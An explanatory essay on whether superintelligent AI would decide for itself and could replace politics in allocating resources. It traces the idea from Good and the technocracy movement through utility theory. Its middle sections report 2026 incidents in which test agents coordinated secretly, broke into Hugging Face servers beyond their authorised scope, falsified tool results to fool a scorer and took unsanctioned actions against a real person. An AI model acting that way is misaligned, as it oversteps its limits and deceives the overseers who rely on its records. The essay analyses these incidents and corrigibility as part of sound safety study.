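# Would superintelligent AI decide for itself, and could it replace politics in allocating resources?

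## What the question asks

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that would far exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. People who expect such a system tend to ask both whether it would make its own decisions, and do so purely rationally, and whether its rational optimisation could replace politics in settling who gets which resources. The second idea already has some popular appeal. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* reports a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was over 75% among Chinese respondents, 40% among Americans and 31% among Britons. Some respondents may have been expressing dissatisfaction with politicians more than confidence in AI.

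### The ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician Irving John Good gave the idea of superintelligence its classic form. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; most writers date it to 1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. Good defined it as a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", however clever the man. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Some transcriptions leave out this condition, but Gizmodo prints it.

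Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, and a few years later he thought it more likely than not that it would arrive within the twentieth century. As of October 2026, no developer has yet shown a system that meets his definition. The strongest systems solve mathematics problems that most specialists can't, and they write software for hours at a time. People still decide what research to pursue and intervene in many of the longer tasks.

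Good's 1962 essay already linked such machines to government, moving from machines that give advice to machines that govern in about a page. Good expected that machines with the right motivation could make useful political and economic suggestions. He thought they would need to, because they would eliminate disease, causing overpopulation, and design cheap robots, causing unemployment. He ultimately wanted a single "oracle" under the control of the United Nations, because he feared that several would come into conflict. He also imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit and deciding to merge, which he called a possible route to world government.

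### What "independent" can mean

An independent decision is a choice that a system makes without a human selecting or approving it. A program that pays every invoice below a fixed sum acts without approval, but makes no significant choice. A system told to cut hospital waiting times, and free to hire staff or rearrange operations, chooses how to pursue a goal it was given. A system that decides whether cutting waiting times is worth the money chooses the goal itself.

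A machine can gain a great deal of freedom in choosing means while its ends stay fixed. A homing missile corrects its course without anyone approving each turn, but somebody else picked the target. Some object that machines cannot have motives because they feel no pleasure or pain, and Good replied that homing missiles behave as if they had motives. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) made the same distinction between means and ends for far more capable machines. People would hand them every problem of science and technology, and the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

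Lechterman imagines a system on the other side of that line, an "algocrat" that would govern by its own judgments about justice and the common good after analysing all the digitised content in the world. It would know what citizens prefer and decide for itself which of those preferences deserved any weight.

A decision can baffle a machine's designers and still serve exactly the aim they gave the machine, so surprise does not by itself show independence of this stronger sort. The two are easy to confuse because, as Good rightly observed, people tend to credit a machine with a judgement when its designers do not fully understand the logic of its decision.

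### What "rational" can mean

Consistency is the least demanding meaning. Someone who prefers a clinic to a bus line, the bus line to a flood wall, and the flood wall to the clinic is inconsistent. Whichever project the budget funded, they would prefer one of the others.

Effectiveness is a stronger requirement, because an effective agent must choose means that achieve its goals. Philosophers call this instrumental rationality. AI research has mostly used these two meanings. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* relates the field's criterion for intelligence to statistical and economic notions of rationality, in everyday terms the ability to make good decisions, plans and inferences. In that tradition, a decision is good relative to a goal that comes from somewhere else.

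In the most demanding sense, being rational means being right about what is worth wanting. A ruler who wanted to starve a province could have perfectly consistent preferences and pursue them with great skill, but most people would hesitate to call him reasonable. A superintelligence could likewise be consistent and skilled without having good goals. Anyone who expects it to be fair because it will be rational needs to argue that skill in reaching goals leads to having good ones.

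### What a budget involves

Allocation means deciding who or what gets which resources. Distribution is the part of allocation that concerns how resources are divided among people. A public budget is an example of allocation.

Suppose a health ministry has 100 million to spend and two programmes to choose from, each of which would use the whole sum. Programme A would add 4,000 years of healthy life, all outside the country's poorest region. Programme B would add 3,000, all inside it. (The figures are invented.)

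Part of the ministry's problem is factual. Trials, records and forecasts can help establish whether 4,000 and 3,000 are the right numbers. Another part is a trade-off between people. A wins if every year of life counts the same, but if a year in the poorest region counts *w* times as much as a year elsewhere, B scores 3,000 × *w* and wins if *w* is greater than 4/3. The last part is authority, because somebody has to collect the 100 million from taxpayers, and the patients who lose have to put up with the result.

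Optimisation means finding the option that scores highest on a stated objective within stated limits. Given the spending limit, the two estimates and a *w* of 1.5, an optimiser returns B, by 4,500 to 4,000. This is trivial for two programmes but beyond any human staff for fifty thousand that affect one another, and here a superintelligence could be very useful. It could also improve the estimates and show the ministry that the answer changes when *w* passes 4/3, but that would not tell the ministry what *w* ought to be. An optimiser works directly on the facts and the search for the best option. It handles the trade-off only after somebody has written the weights into the objective, and no amount of computing gives its answer the authority to oblige the losers to accept it.

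Lechterman discusses a proposal for the system to learn the weights from the public, which the writer Jamie Susskind calls "data democracy". A central system would use data on citizens' travel, purchases, searches and even metabolic rates to infer what they want, and this would supplement or replace votes. Lechterman doubts that such data reveal what people value, since much online behaviour reflects habits they would like to break. He also points out that some people want to dominate or abuse others. Somebody must then decide whether those wants count, which is again a decision about weights.

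Politics is how people with conflicting interests and values reach decisions that bind them all. In a democracy, the people bound by the decisions share the power to make them as equals, either by voting on measures themselves or by electing others to do so. When a democracy sets a budget, officials estimate the effects of the options, parties fight over how much each effect should count, and a vote authorizes the result. Legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions, and it is separate from the ability to make good ones. For example, an accountant who seized a stranger's savings and doubled them would still have had no right to take the money, despite investing it well.

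### The old hope of government by calculation

Long before computers, some thinkers hoped that calculation could settle the matter. Leibniz, in *The True Method*, which probably dates from 1677, asked why mathematicians escape the quarrels of other fields. He answered that they can test their results easily, using only ink and paper. To check that 1,677 times 365 makes 612,105, one can cast out nines instead of laying out 365 piles of 1,677 stones. This means adding up the digits of each number until a single digit remains. The factors give 3 and 5, their product 15 gives 6, and 612,105 also gives 6. A mismatch would have revealed an error.

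Leibniz wanted the same convenience for every subject. As Li (2023) explains in *Operatio per characteres*, he hoped to break all complex concepts down into simple ones and give each a sign, so that thinking would become calculating. The reply to anyone who doubted a conclusion would be "Let us calculate, sir." Leibniz expected the method to be a great help in politics, but he always added that it could establish only what reasoning can draw from the information given, and that where facts ran short it would yield only the most probable answer.

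That qualification seems to mean that the method cannot determine the ministry's *w*. Leibniz could hope for more because he thought that moral philosophy rested on metaphysics and that metaphysical claims could be proved. For a reader who does not share that belief, the method applies only to the factual part of the budget.

The next version came out of the French Revolution. Martínez Mesa (2021), in *Saint-Simon y los orígenes del pensamiento tecnocrático*, traces technocratic thought to the social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon and his school, who looked to science and its laws after years of revolution and war. Kafka, in *The Administration of Things*, shows that the idea of replacing the government of persons with the administration of things was Auguste Comte's, from an 1822 essay that Saint-Simon had commissioned. The slogan is traditionally credited to Saint-Simon. Comte opposed arbitrary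 power, whoever held it, and argued that a whole people ruling itself would be just as arbitrary as a king, with greater disadvantages. In his plan, experts would discover the laws of social development, and those laws would prescribe what to do in each era. The socialist writer Hal Draper was more critical of Saint-Simon's schemes, which he thought amounted to administering men as if they were things.

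Engels reached the slogan by a different argument in *Anti-Dühring* (1877), which made it famous among Marxists. In his account, the state exists to hold down an exploited class. When society takes over the means of production, classes disappear, the state has nobody left to repress, and it dies out. The administration of things and the planned running of production remain. Engels also assumed that modern industry could already secure everyone a sufficient and improving material life. He therefore expected conflicts over shares to lose their cause, and was not proposing to settle them by calculation.

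The philosopher Isaiah Berlin identified the shared assumption in his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, which Kafka quotes. Berlin said that where people agree on ends, only questions of means are left, and "experts or machines" can settle those. Agreement on ends would still leave the problem of enforcement. Kafka recounts a metaphor that the historian Isaac Deutscher attributed to Trotsky, in which a policeman can use his baton to direct traffic or to break up a demonstration. Deutscher hoped that in a classless society the policeman would only direct traffic. Kafka replies that drivers obey the traffic policeman partly because he is holding a baton.

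The technocracy movement tried to turn the hope into a programme in the United States during the Depression. Its leader, Howard Scott, wanted engineers to replace politicians and units of energy to replace prices. Citizens would receive energy certificates that expired if not spent within the year, so that nobody could accumulate capital. According to American Heritage's *Howard Scott and his technocratic utopia*, Harold Loeb, another leading technocrat, promised that nobody would need to work more than about four hours a day, four days a week. The article also raises the questions of how anyone would measure the energy that goes into a service business, and whether the certificates were simply another price system.

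One widely circulated picture from the movement showed a streetcar whose passengers kept riding on the dangerous outer platform even though the law forbade it. The engineer's solution was to build cars without platforms. This is a good solution because almost everyone agrees that passengers should be kept from falling off, but people seldom agree that much about what a budget should achieve.

Temple (1944), a critic on the left, quotes Scott dismissing as "grandiose nonsense" the belief that multiplying human opinions comes close to divine omniscience. The movement's magazine, The Technocrat (1937), declared democracy inapplicable to the American continent and wrongly calculated that the price system would break down by 1940. The socialist article *Technocracy* reprints a reply to the movement from January 1933 by Al Smith, a former governor of New York. Smith said that Washington had just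 finished an era of government by engineers, and the people did not seem to like it. He meant President Hoover, an engineer whom voters had rejected two months earlier. Akin (1977), in *Technocracy and the American dream*, blames the movement's rapid decline on its failure to reconcile rule by a technical elite with democracy.

### The conditions for replacing politics

Before optimisation by a superintelligence could do the work that politics does, several things would have to hold.

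1. The system makes decisions of its own, at least about means, without a person approving each one.
2. Its choices are consistent enough to count as pursuing something. That depends on whether greater intelligence makes a system more rational, and the behaviour of present systems offers some evidence.
3. It has an objective to maximise, and the objective settles the trade-offs between people: a *w* for every group and every good.
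4. It has the information and the computing power to maximise that objective. Economists argued for decades over whether a central planner could, and governments have since let algorithms allocate money and services on a smaller scale.
5. It has authority. People may accept its decisions as binding, in which case they need an answer to those who value democracy even when AI decides better. Or they may lose the power to refuse. That could happen through many small delegations, which is known as gradual disempowerment, or after a handover, a deliberate transfer of governing authority that AI company leaders were disputing in 2026.

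The last condition can hold without the third and fourth. A system with a crude objective and poor information could still end up controlling the budget, and people would then have lost their politics without getting the optimal allocation meant to replace it.

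## How AI systems come to make decisions of their own

To replace politics, an AI system would first have to make decisions without a person approving each one. AI agents, which are models that work through tasks by themselves using software tools, already do this. In July 2026, several hundred agents taking a test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to, and OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until a week after it ended.

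### From instruction to action

An agent is built around a language model, a program that continues a text. A second program, called a harness, gives the model a person's instruction. The model writes out its reasoning and then a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or open a web page. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This can go on for days, and the person may read none of the text.

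OpenAI gives a small example in its technical report on the incident. During training, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show an exact time as its last update. The site had no way to set that time. The agent searched the machine it was running on, found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time.

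The person who set this task chose only the time on the post. The instruction did not mention tampering with the machine, presumably because nobody had thought of it. That left the matter to the agent's plan, which was to look for another way in. The plan led to a subgoal that was not in the instruction, control of the machine, and the agent achieved it through a series of tool calls. A person could have stepped in at any of these points. The tool call was the last chance because it changes something outside the model's own text.

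The goal a model learns in training can also introduce a choice, before anyone gives the model an instruction. Language models first learn to predict human writing. Developers then train them by reinforcement. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempts, and training makes whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. This reinforces whatever the grader scores highly, which may differ from what the developer intended.

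To use invented figures, suppose a model attempts a task 100 times, and the task is impossible to do honestly. In 97 attempts it fails honestly and scores 0 each time. In the other three it cheats, the grader doesn't notice, and it scores 1 each time. Training on these scores will make the model more likely to cheat instead of failing honestly. Somebody decided what to score, but no developer decided that the model should cheat.

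Something similar happened at OpenAI, where the agent that changed the time on the post received a positive reward. Another agent was also rewarded after it had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but found a flaw in the setup and copied the original into its answer. OpenAI later reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more frequent over one of the training runs that produced the main model in the July attack.

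### The attack on Hugging Face

The test was a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves success. The instructions said that getting the flag any other way would count as a failure. Many of the exercises seem to have been impossible. The test's creators put the share at 30 to 40%, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

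Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what happened next, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone. But on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a note in a software store that all the agents could reach, asking for ideas. Others found the note and replied. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

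The agents worked out within hours how to compute the flag for any task. Submitting it would have earned them a perfect score. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that a grader would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but hundreds of agents then spent days trying to get past the one they expected. They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions, and find out how the scoring worked. They were interested in Hugging Face mainly because they thought it might hold clues about the scoring.

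The first accounts gave a simpler motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's August report still describes the agents as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment and counted the motives that appeared in it. An agent could have several.

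| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore and see what turned up | 44 |
| To carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| To reset the target program | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60% of them, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. These counts are rough because the investigators had far too much text to read and gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind a small share of the attackers. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they had no time to check this classification in detail. OpenAI could also redact the report, though the investigators state that it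 removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they mark it. The evidence about motives is text that the models wrote while working, which can leave out part of what produces their behaviour, so "wanted" and "believed" are partly shorthand here.

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90% of the agents active on the message board at the time joined in. At least one refused, describing the attack as malicious. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

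METR (2025) had already found that models cheated in its evaluations even though they were aware that users did not intend this.

### The British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. Two weeks after the attack, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* attributes the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

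In the most serious case, Mythos 5 targeted the human maintainer of a software project, who rejected the code it offered. AISI called this its clearest example of an agent, without specific instructions, using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

The rate of ten runs in 122, about 8%, is a poor guide to what the same models would do in ordinary use. AISI was testing the most they could do, so it gave them open internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists five factors that AISI thought might have contributed, including that nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. AISI accepted that its own design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

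Vague instructions may explain much of the AISI incident, but they explain much less of the OpenAI one. AISI's agents could have taken the absence of a rule as permission. The agents at OpenAI had instructions that named the one acceptable method, and many of them discussed that limit at length before crossing it.

### Whether the agents chose an end

In both tests, agents chose methods that nobody had authorised. It is less clear whether any of them decided for itself what was worth pursuing.

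Most of what the agents did at Hugging Face seems to have been a means to another goal. One agent that coordinated hundreds of others sent agents to check whether Hugging Face's network led to the programs it had to break. They found no connection, and it seemed to stop pursuing the attack. An agent whose goal was the break-in itself would presumably have carried on. The evidence is imperfect, because this agent's transcript stops soon afterwards and it may simply have run out of budget.

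The help that agents gave one another fits this explanation less easily. Their instructions did not mention helping, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. One agent with a large budget left considered ending its run early to do this, and wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It thought it had already disqualified itself by seeing the flag, so it had little to lose. But other agents set up signals to send the group information after they had finished, and remarked that they would get nothing from it.

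An agent that has to pass its own test but also works for the success of hundreds of others has at least widened the goal it was given, though the wider goal was still to pass tests. The agents reasoned a great deal about how to pass and very little about whether passing was worth a break-in. The agent that refused to join came closer to choosing a goal than the ones that attacked, because it put something else above its score. But even in that case, the developer had probably trained it to avoid malicious acts.

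#### A badly set task

One explanation blames the people who ran the test, because they set impossible tasks, gave credit only for the flag, and left a way out of the test environment. OpenAI's figures support this. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also later found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when a model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. If ordinary operating conditions make that much difference, the tendency can hardly be a fixed aim that the model pursues regardless of its instructions.

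The agents understood the task, which is a problem for this account. Similarly, a person who reads a "no entry" sign aloud and then walks in understands the sign, even if it is in front of the only door.

#### Imitation of people

Language models learn from human writing, which often describes hackers, loyal comrades and heroic sacrifices. The agents wrote about honour, fairness and gut feelings, and asked for volunteers. Their scruples were also inconsistent. One agent found that it could email a researcher from a machine the agents had broken into, and asked the group for permission. Another vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, although that agent had found the stolen credentials and the first way into Hugging Face. People who break rules together often keep odd rules of their own, so a model imitating them might do the same.

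Imitation of human writing explains how the agents talked better than it explains when the behaviour developed. The model learned from human writing first, but OpenAI found that probing of the environment and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents increased later, during reinforcement learning.

#### A learned drive

The third explanation is that reinforcement produced a lasting tendency to get the score by any method that worked. OpenAI trained the main model for persistence, and the longer it let models work on a task, the more likely they were to join the message board. Agents also began leaving notes during training. In May, an agent that could not reach a protein database file left a message asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to reply, and OpenAI says training then reinforced the use of improvised channels.

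An agent's drive for its own score cannot by itself explain why it would give that score up. OpenAI suggests that this behavior comes from training in which agents worked together using an official tool and earned reward by cooperating. The models may then have kept cooperating with agents that had unrelated tasks.

These explanations are compatible, and the most likely account combines them: reinforcement made the agents persistent and willing to overstep their limits, human writing gave them roles to fall into, and impossible tasks triggered the behaviour. The evidence on how much each contributed is weak. An obvious experiment would be to tell the same agents that no grader reads their records and see whether they stop, but Wijk and colleagues could not run it. OpenAI had locked the main model away, and its agreement with them excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training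 and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that in July METR had asked companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training had produced them, ideally with independent researchers.

Even if such a system chooses only the means to its goals, that is only partly reassuring for the people it might govern. Suppose a system runs a health service and is rewarded for shorter recorded waiting times. If it can't find enough surgeons, it could reduce the recorded time by removing patients from the list. It would still be pursuing the goal people gave it, or at least the version they measured, but the patients would still not have had their operations. The 66 agents that sought infrastructure or credentials raise a related worry because, according to one theory, capable agents will seek resources whatever their final goal.

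### Training a system to accept correction

Developers could try to give a system perfect goals, but they cannot reliably check whether they have succeeded. So they also train systems to let people stop and correct them, even when the system is confident that the people are wrong.

Claude's constitution is a public document in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. As Exame's *Dario Amodei* (2026) describes it, one of Claude's priorities is to avoid undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Claude must preserve the ability of legitimately responsible people to interrupt its actions, correct it and check how it works, even when it is sure of its reasoning or thinks another choice would be better. This does not require Claude to obey every user, or even Anthropic.

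It can make sense to have a system give way to its overseers even when it is probably right. Suppose, again using invented figures, that a system disagrees with its overseers 100 times and is right 95 times. Each correct override gains 1, and each wrong one loses 50. If the system always overrides them, it gains 95 and loses 250, so people would be better off if it always gave way. With these figures, overriding does more good than harm only if the system is right more than 50 times in 51, or about 98% of the time. The system's confidence can't show that it is right that often, because training that gave it a mistaken goal could easily have made it confident as well.

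The argument depends on errors being serious and on nobody being able to verify how often the system is right. If errors were minor and easy to reverse, deferring to humans would mostly mean accepting 95 human mistakes. That may be why Anthropic ties the rule to the current phase of development.

OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is its Model Spec. Under the 2025 version, models were to pursue only the goals that their instructions entail, and not to treat other goals, such as self-preservation or accumulating credentials, as ends in themselves. Because this rule concerns the ends a model chooses, it would not clearly have covered the agents of July 2026, which collected credentials as a means of passing a test.

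Developers can train a model to accept correction by putting it in situations where it has good reasons to continue but a person tells it to stop, and rewarding it when it stops. Because this goal also comes from training, the model might learn to accept correction in general, or only in situations that resemble the training.

The agents at OpenAI were willing to accept correction from one another. They invented "holds" and "vetoes" to stop each other from damaging shared work, and often respected them. The agent that wanted to email a researcher dropped the idea when it received the veto. Some agents treated the message board as a proper authority and reported problems there when they could have looked for a human. Developers want roughly this kind of deference, but toward humans rather than other agents.

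Exame reports that Anthropic recognises the limits of its constitution. The document describes the behaviour Anthropic wants but does not prove that a model will always behave that way. Anthropic also trained Mythos 5, the model that took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's test. Publishing rules still lets outsiders compare a system's conduct with what its developer promised.

Oversight also needs accurate records and people who act on them. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident contain tool results that agents falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, and the agents seem to have been trying to fool the automatic scorer, with little sign that they meant to deceive people. The same methods could still mislead a human who relied on the transcript.

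OpenAI's staff had warnings before the attack. On 27 June an alert led them to agents in an earlier run of ExploitGym that were using the software store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The agents' heavy use crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI removed the compromised version and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but by the next day there was a new message board in the replacement. OpenAI now points to an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model examines risky tool calls and either blocks them or asks the user. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This mode restores approval as the last step before an action takes effect, although another AI would do most of the approving.

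A system that accepts correction must also work out whose correction to accept. The constitution tells Claude not to help individuals or small groups gain illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks, and suggests judging legitimacy by transparency, accountability and respect for recognised processes. These criteria are sensible, but the system has to apply them itself. If two people each claimed the right to give it orders after a disputed election, it would have to decide which of them to obey.

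## Whether greater intelligence makes a system more rational

A system that makes its own decisions could still make them inconsistently, opening a clinic one year and closing it the next for no reason. To replace politics in allocating resources, it would need preferences stable enough to make its decisions coherent. Several early writers on superintelligence expected intelligence alone to make a system's preferences stable, based on a theorem from the 1940s. Most of them did not expect intelligence to give it good goals as well, contrary to a long tradition in moral philosophy.

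### Expected utility

Decision theorists treat a choice under uncertainty as a choice between lotteries. A lottery in this sense is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Building a flood wall is a lottery, because the flood may never come. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions, or axioms, for an agent's preferences between lotteries:

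- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 50% chance of X to a 50% chance of Y when both gambles give the same thing otherwise. The same holds for any other chance above zero.
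- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse. No outcome is so good or so bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function, *u*, that gives each outcome a score and makes the agent always prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery that gives outcome *x*₁ with probability *p*₁, *x*₂ with probability *p*₂ and so on, the expected utility is

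*p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …

The scores come from the agent's own choices. Suppose a council prefers a clinic to a bus line, and a bus line to nothing. We can score the clinic 100 and nothing 0, then find the gamble between those two that the council likes exactly as much as a guaranteed bus line. If that gamble gives a 60% chance of the clinic, the bus line scores 60. The council should then prefer a 70% chance of the clinic to a guaranteed bus line, because that gamble scores 70. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every score or adding ten to each would leave the council's choices the same.

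The council only has to choose as if it had done this arithmetic. The axioms don't limit which outcomes score highly, so a council that wanted to flood the town could also satisfy them.

People often break the axioms of expected utility theory. In a version of a test devised by the economist Maurice Allais, people first choose between 1 million dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of 1 million and a 10% chance of 5 million, and many of the same people now go for the 5 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice means that 0.11 × *u*(1 million) is greater than 0.10 × *u*(5 million), and the second means the opposite, so no utility function fits both. Some people stand by both choices even after someone explains this to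 them.

### The argument from sure losses

The usual argument that a machine should obey the axioms, even though people don't, is that breaking them is expensive. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. It pays a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has what it started with and 3 dollars less, and its preferences would lead it to make the same trades again. Economists call this a money pump.

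*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, works through the same loop with pizza toppings. It also repeats an example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose, and so keeps taking taxis from one city to the next. This person follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy, in this case staying at home, would have been better in some respect they care about and worse in none.

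Yudkowsky extends the reasoning to public spending. Robert, a hospital administrator, has 100 million dollars and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. A liver transplant for a five-year-old costs 1 million dollars and saves one life. A dialysis machine costs 100,000 dollars and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down ten dialysis machines, he gives up 30 lives to save one. To avoid such waste, he has to act as if he had put a single price on a life, for instance 500,000 dollars, and buy only what saves lives for less. The rule can fail for very large items, because they may not fit in the budget. Yudkowsky took the story from a psychology experiment in which most participants were angry with Robert for even considering the question.

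Robert could also care more about some lives than others, for example by counting one ten-year-old as equal to five seventy-year-olds. Consistency then requires him to keep to that ratio, because otherwise he could move money around and save more people of one age without losing any of another. But consistency does not determine what the ratio should be, as Yudkowsky acknowledges.

Omohundro used this reasoning in papers from 2007 and 2008 to predict how advanced AI would behave, and Yudkowsky later did the same. As the philosopher Adam Bales restates their case in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, an agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility will sometimes take a loss it could have avoided. A highly capable agent will not take such losses, so it will act as if it maximises expected utility. Omohundro thought that a system able to improve itself would find its own inconsistencies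 and remove them.

Nobody in this debate expects a superintelligence to be perfectly consistent, since comparing every possible choice with every other would take far too much computation. Yudkowsky argues that any unavoidable mistakes would be too subtle for people to notice, so it would still look consistent to them.

If this argument worked, people would know something important about a superintelligence before anyone had built one. It has two serious problems.

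### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described the first in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). For any agent, one can define a utility function *U*(*h*, *a*), where *h* is everything that has happened so far and *a* is an action. The function equals 1 if the agent would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 if it would not. The agent then scores 1 at every step and would have scored less by doing anything else. Even a broken robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximises the utility function defined this way from its behaviour.

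The same objection weakens the money pump argument. An agent that pays to go from A to C to B and back to A has wasted nothing if it wanted the round trip. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, without being cheated by the airline. People who fail Allais's test can similarly defend their choices by pointing out that ending up with nothing is worse if they turned down a guaranteed million.

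Shah accepts that the theorem can be more informative if outcomes are snapshots of the world at one moment. Having A and 3 dollars less is clearly a worse snapshot than having A. But an AI system could care about more than snapshots, as people certainly do. A defendant wants a fair trial as well as the right verdict, and many voters care how a government reached a decision as well as what it decided.

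So the claim that "it will maximise expected utility" does not, by itself, rule out any behaviour. Shah treated whether people would choose to build systems that pursue goals as a separate question, which the theorem doesn't resolve. He was not arguing that advanced AI would be harmless.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that it misses a connection: systems that are useful to think of as maximisers will usually seem to have goals. The twitching robot's utility function is useless for prediction, because nobody can write it down without already knowing how the robot will twitch. "It is trying to win" is a much more useful description of a chess program, because an observer can use it to predict how most games will end without listing the moves. Whether it helps to think of a system as a maximiser is therefore a good test of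 whether the system has goals, but this doesn't show that intelligent systems will pass the test.

### Options an agent cannot rank

The second problem concerns completeness, the requirement that an agent rank all its options against each other. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem proves the claim the argument depends on, because an agent can leave some options unranked and still avoid sure losses.

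Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them. An official might have no preference between a new library and a new hospice. If the official is indifferent, adding one book to the library would settle the matter in its favour. If the official still has no preference after the book is added, they have a gap in their preferences. Completeness rules out such gaps. No utility function can represent this one, because the hospice would need the same score as the library both with and without the extra book, but the official prefers the library with the book to the library without it.

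A gap in its preferences seems to make an agent easy to exploit. Suppose it has the library. It has no preference between the library and the hospice, so it might agree to swap. It also has no preference between the hospice and a library with a thousand books missing, so it might swap again and end up with a worse library than it started with.

Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule gives up the full library, takes the hospice and then refuses the depleted library. It loses nothing by its own standards, because it did not prefer the depleted library to the hospice. Thornley proves that the rule always works this way if the agent can foresee the trades on offer and its definite preferences are transitive. He also points out that the most careful money-pump arguments for the other three axioms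 assume completeness, so they do not apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

Yudkowsky was not convinced. According to the later post *Superintelligence isn’t Approximated by a Rational Agent*, he asked Thornley for an example of actual behavior that is incoherent but not dominated. Other critics replied that the rule fills gaps in the agent's preferences as the agent makes choices. Once the agent has given up the full library, it treats the hospice as better than the depleted library, much as if it had picked a utility function at random and stuck to it. That may well be a fair description, but accepting it means accepting that the agent's ranking depends on which offers happened to come first, and nobody can predict such an agent's choices from a fixed goal.

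Thornley hopes to use gaps in an agent's preferences to help developers who want a system to accept correction. An agent with no preference between people switching it off today and next year would have no reason to give anything up to prevent either.

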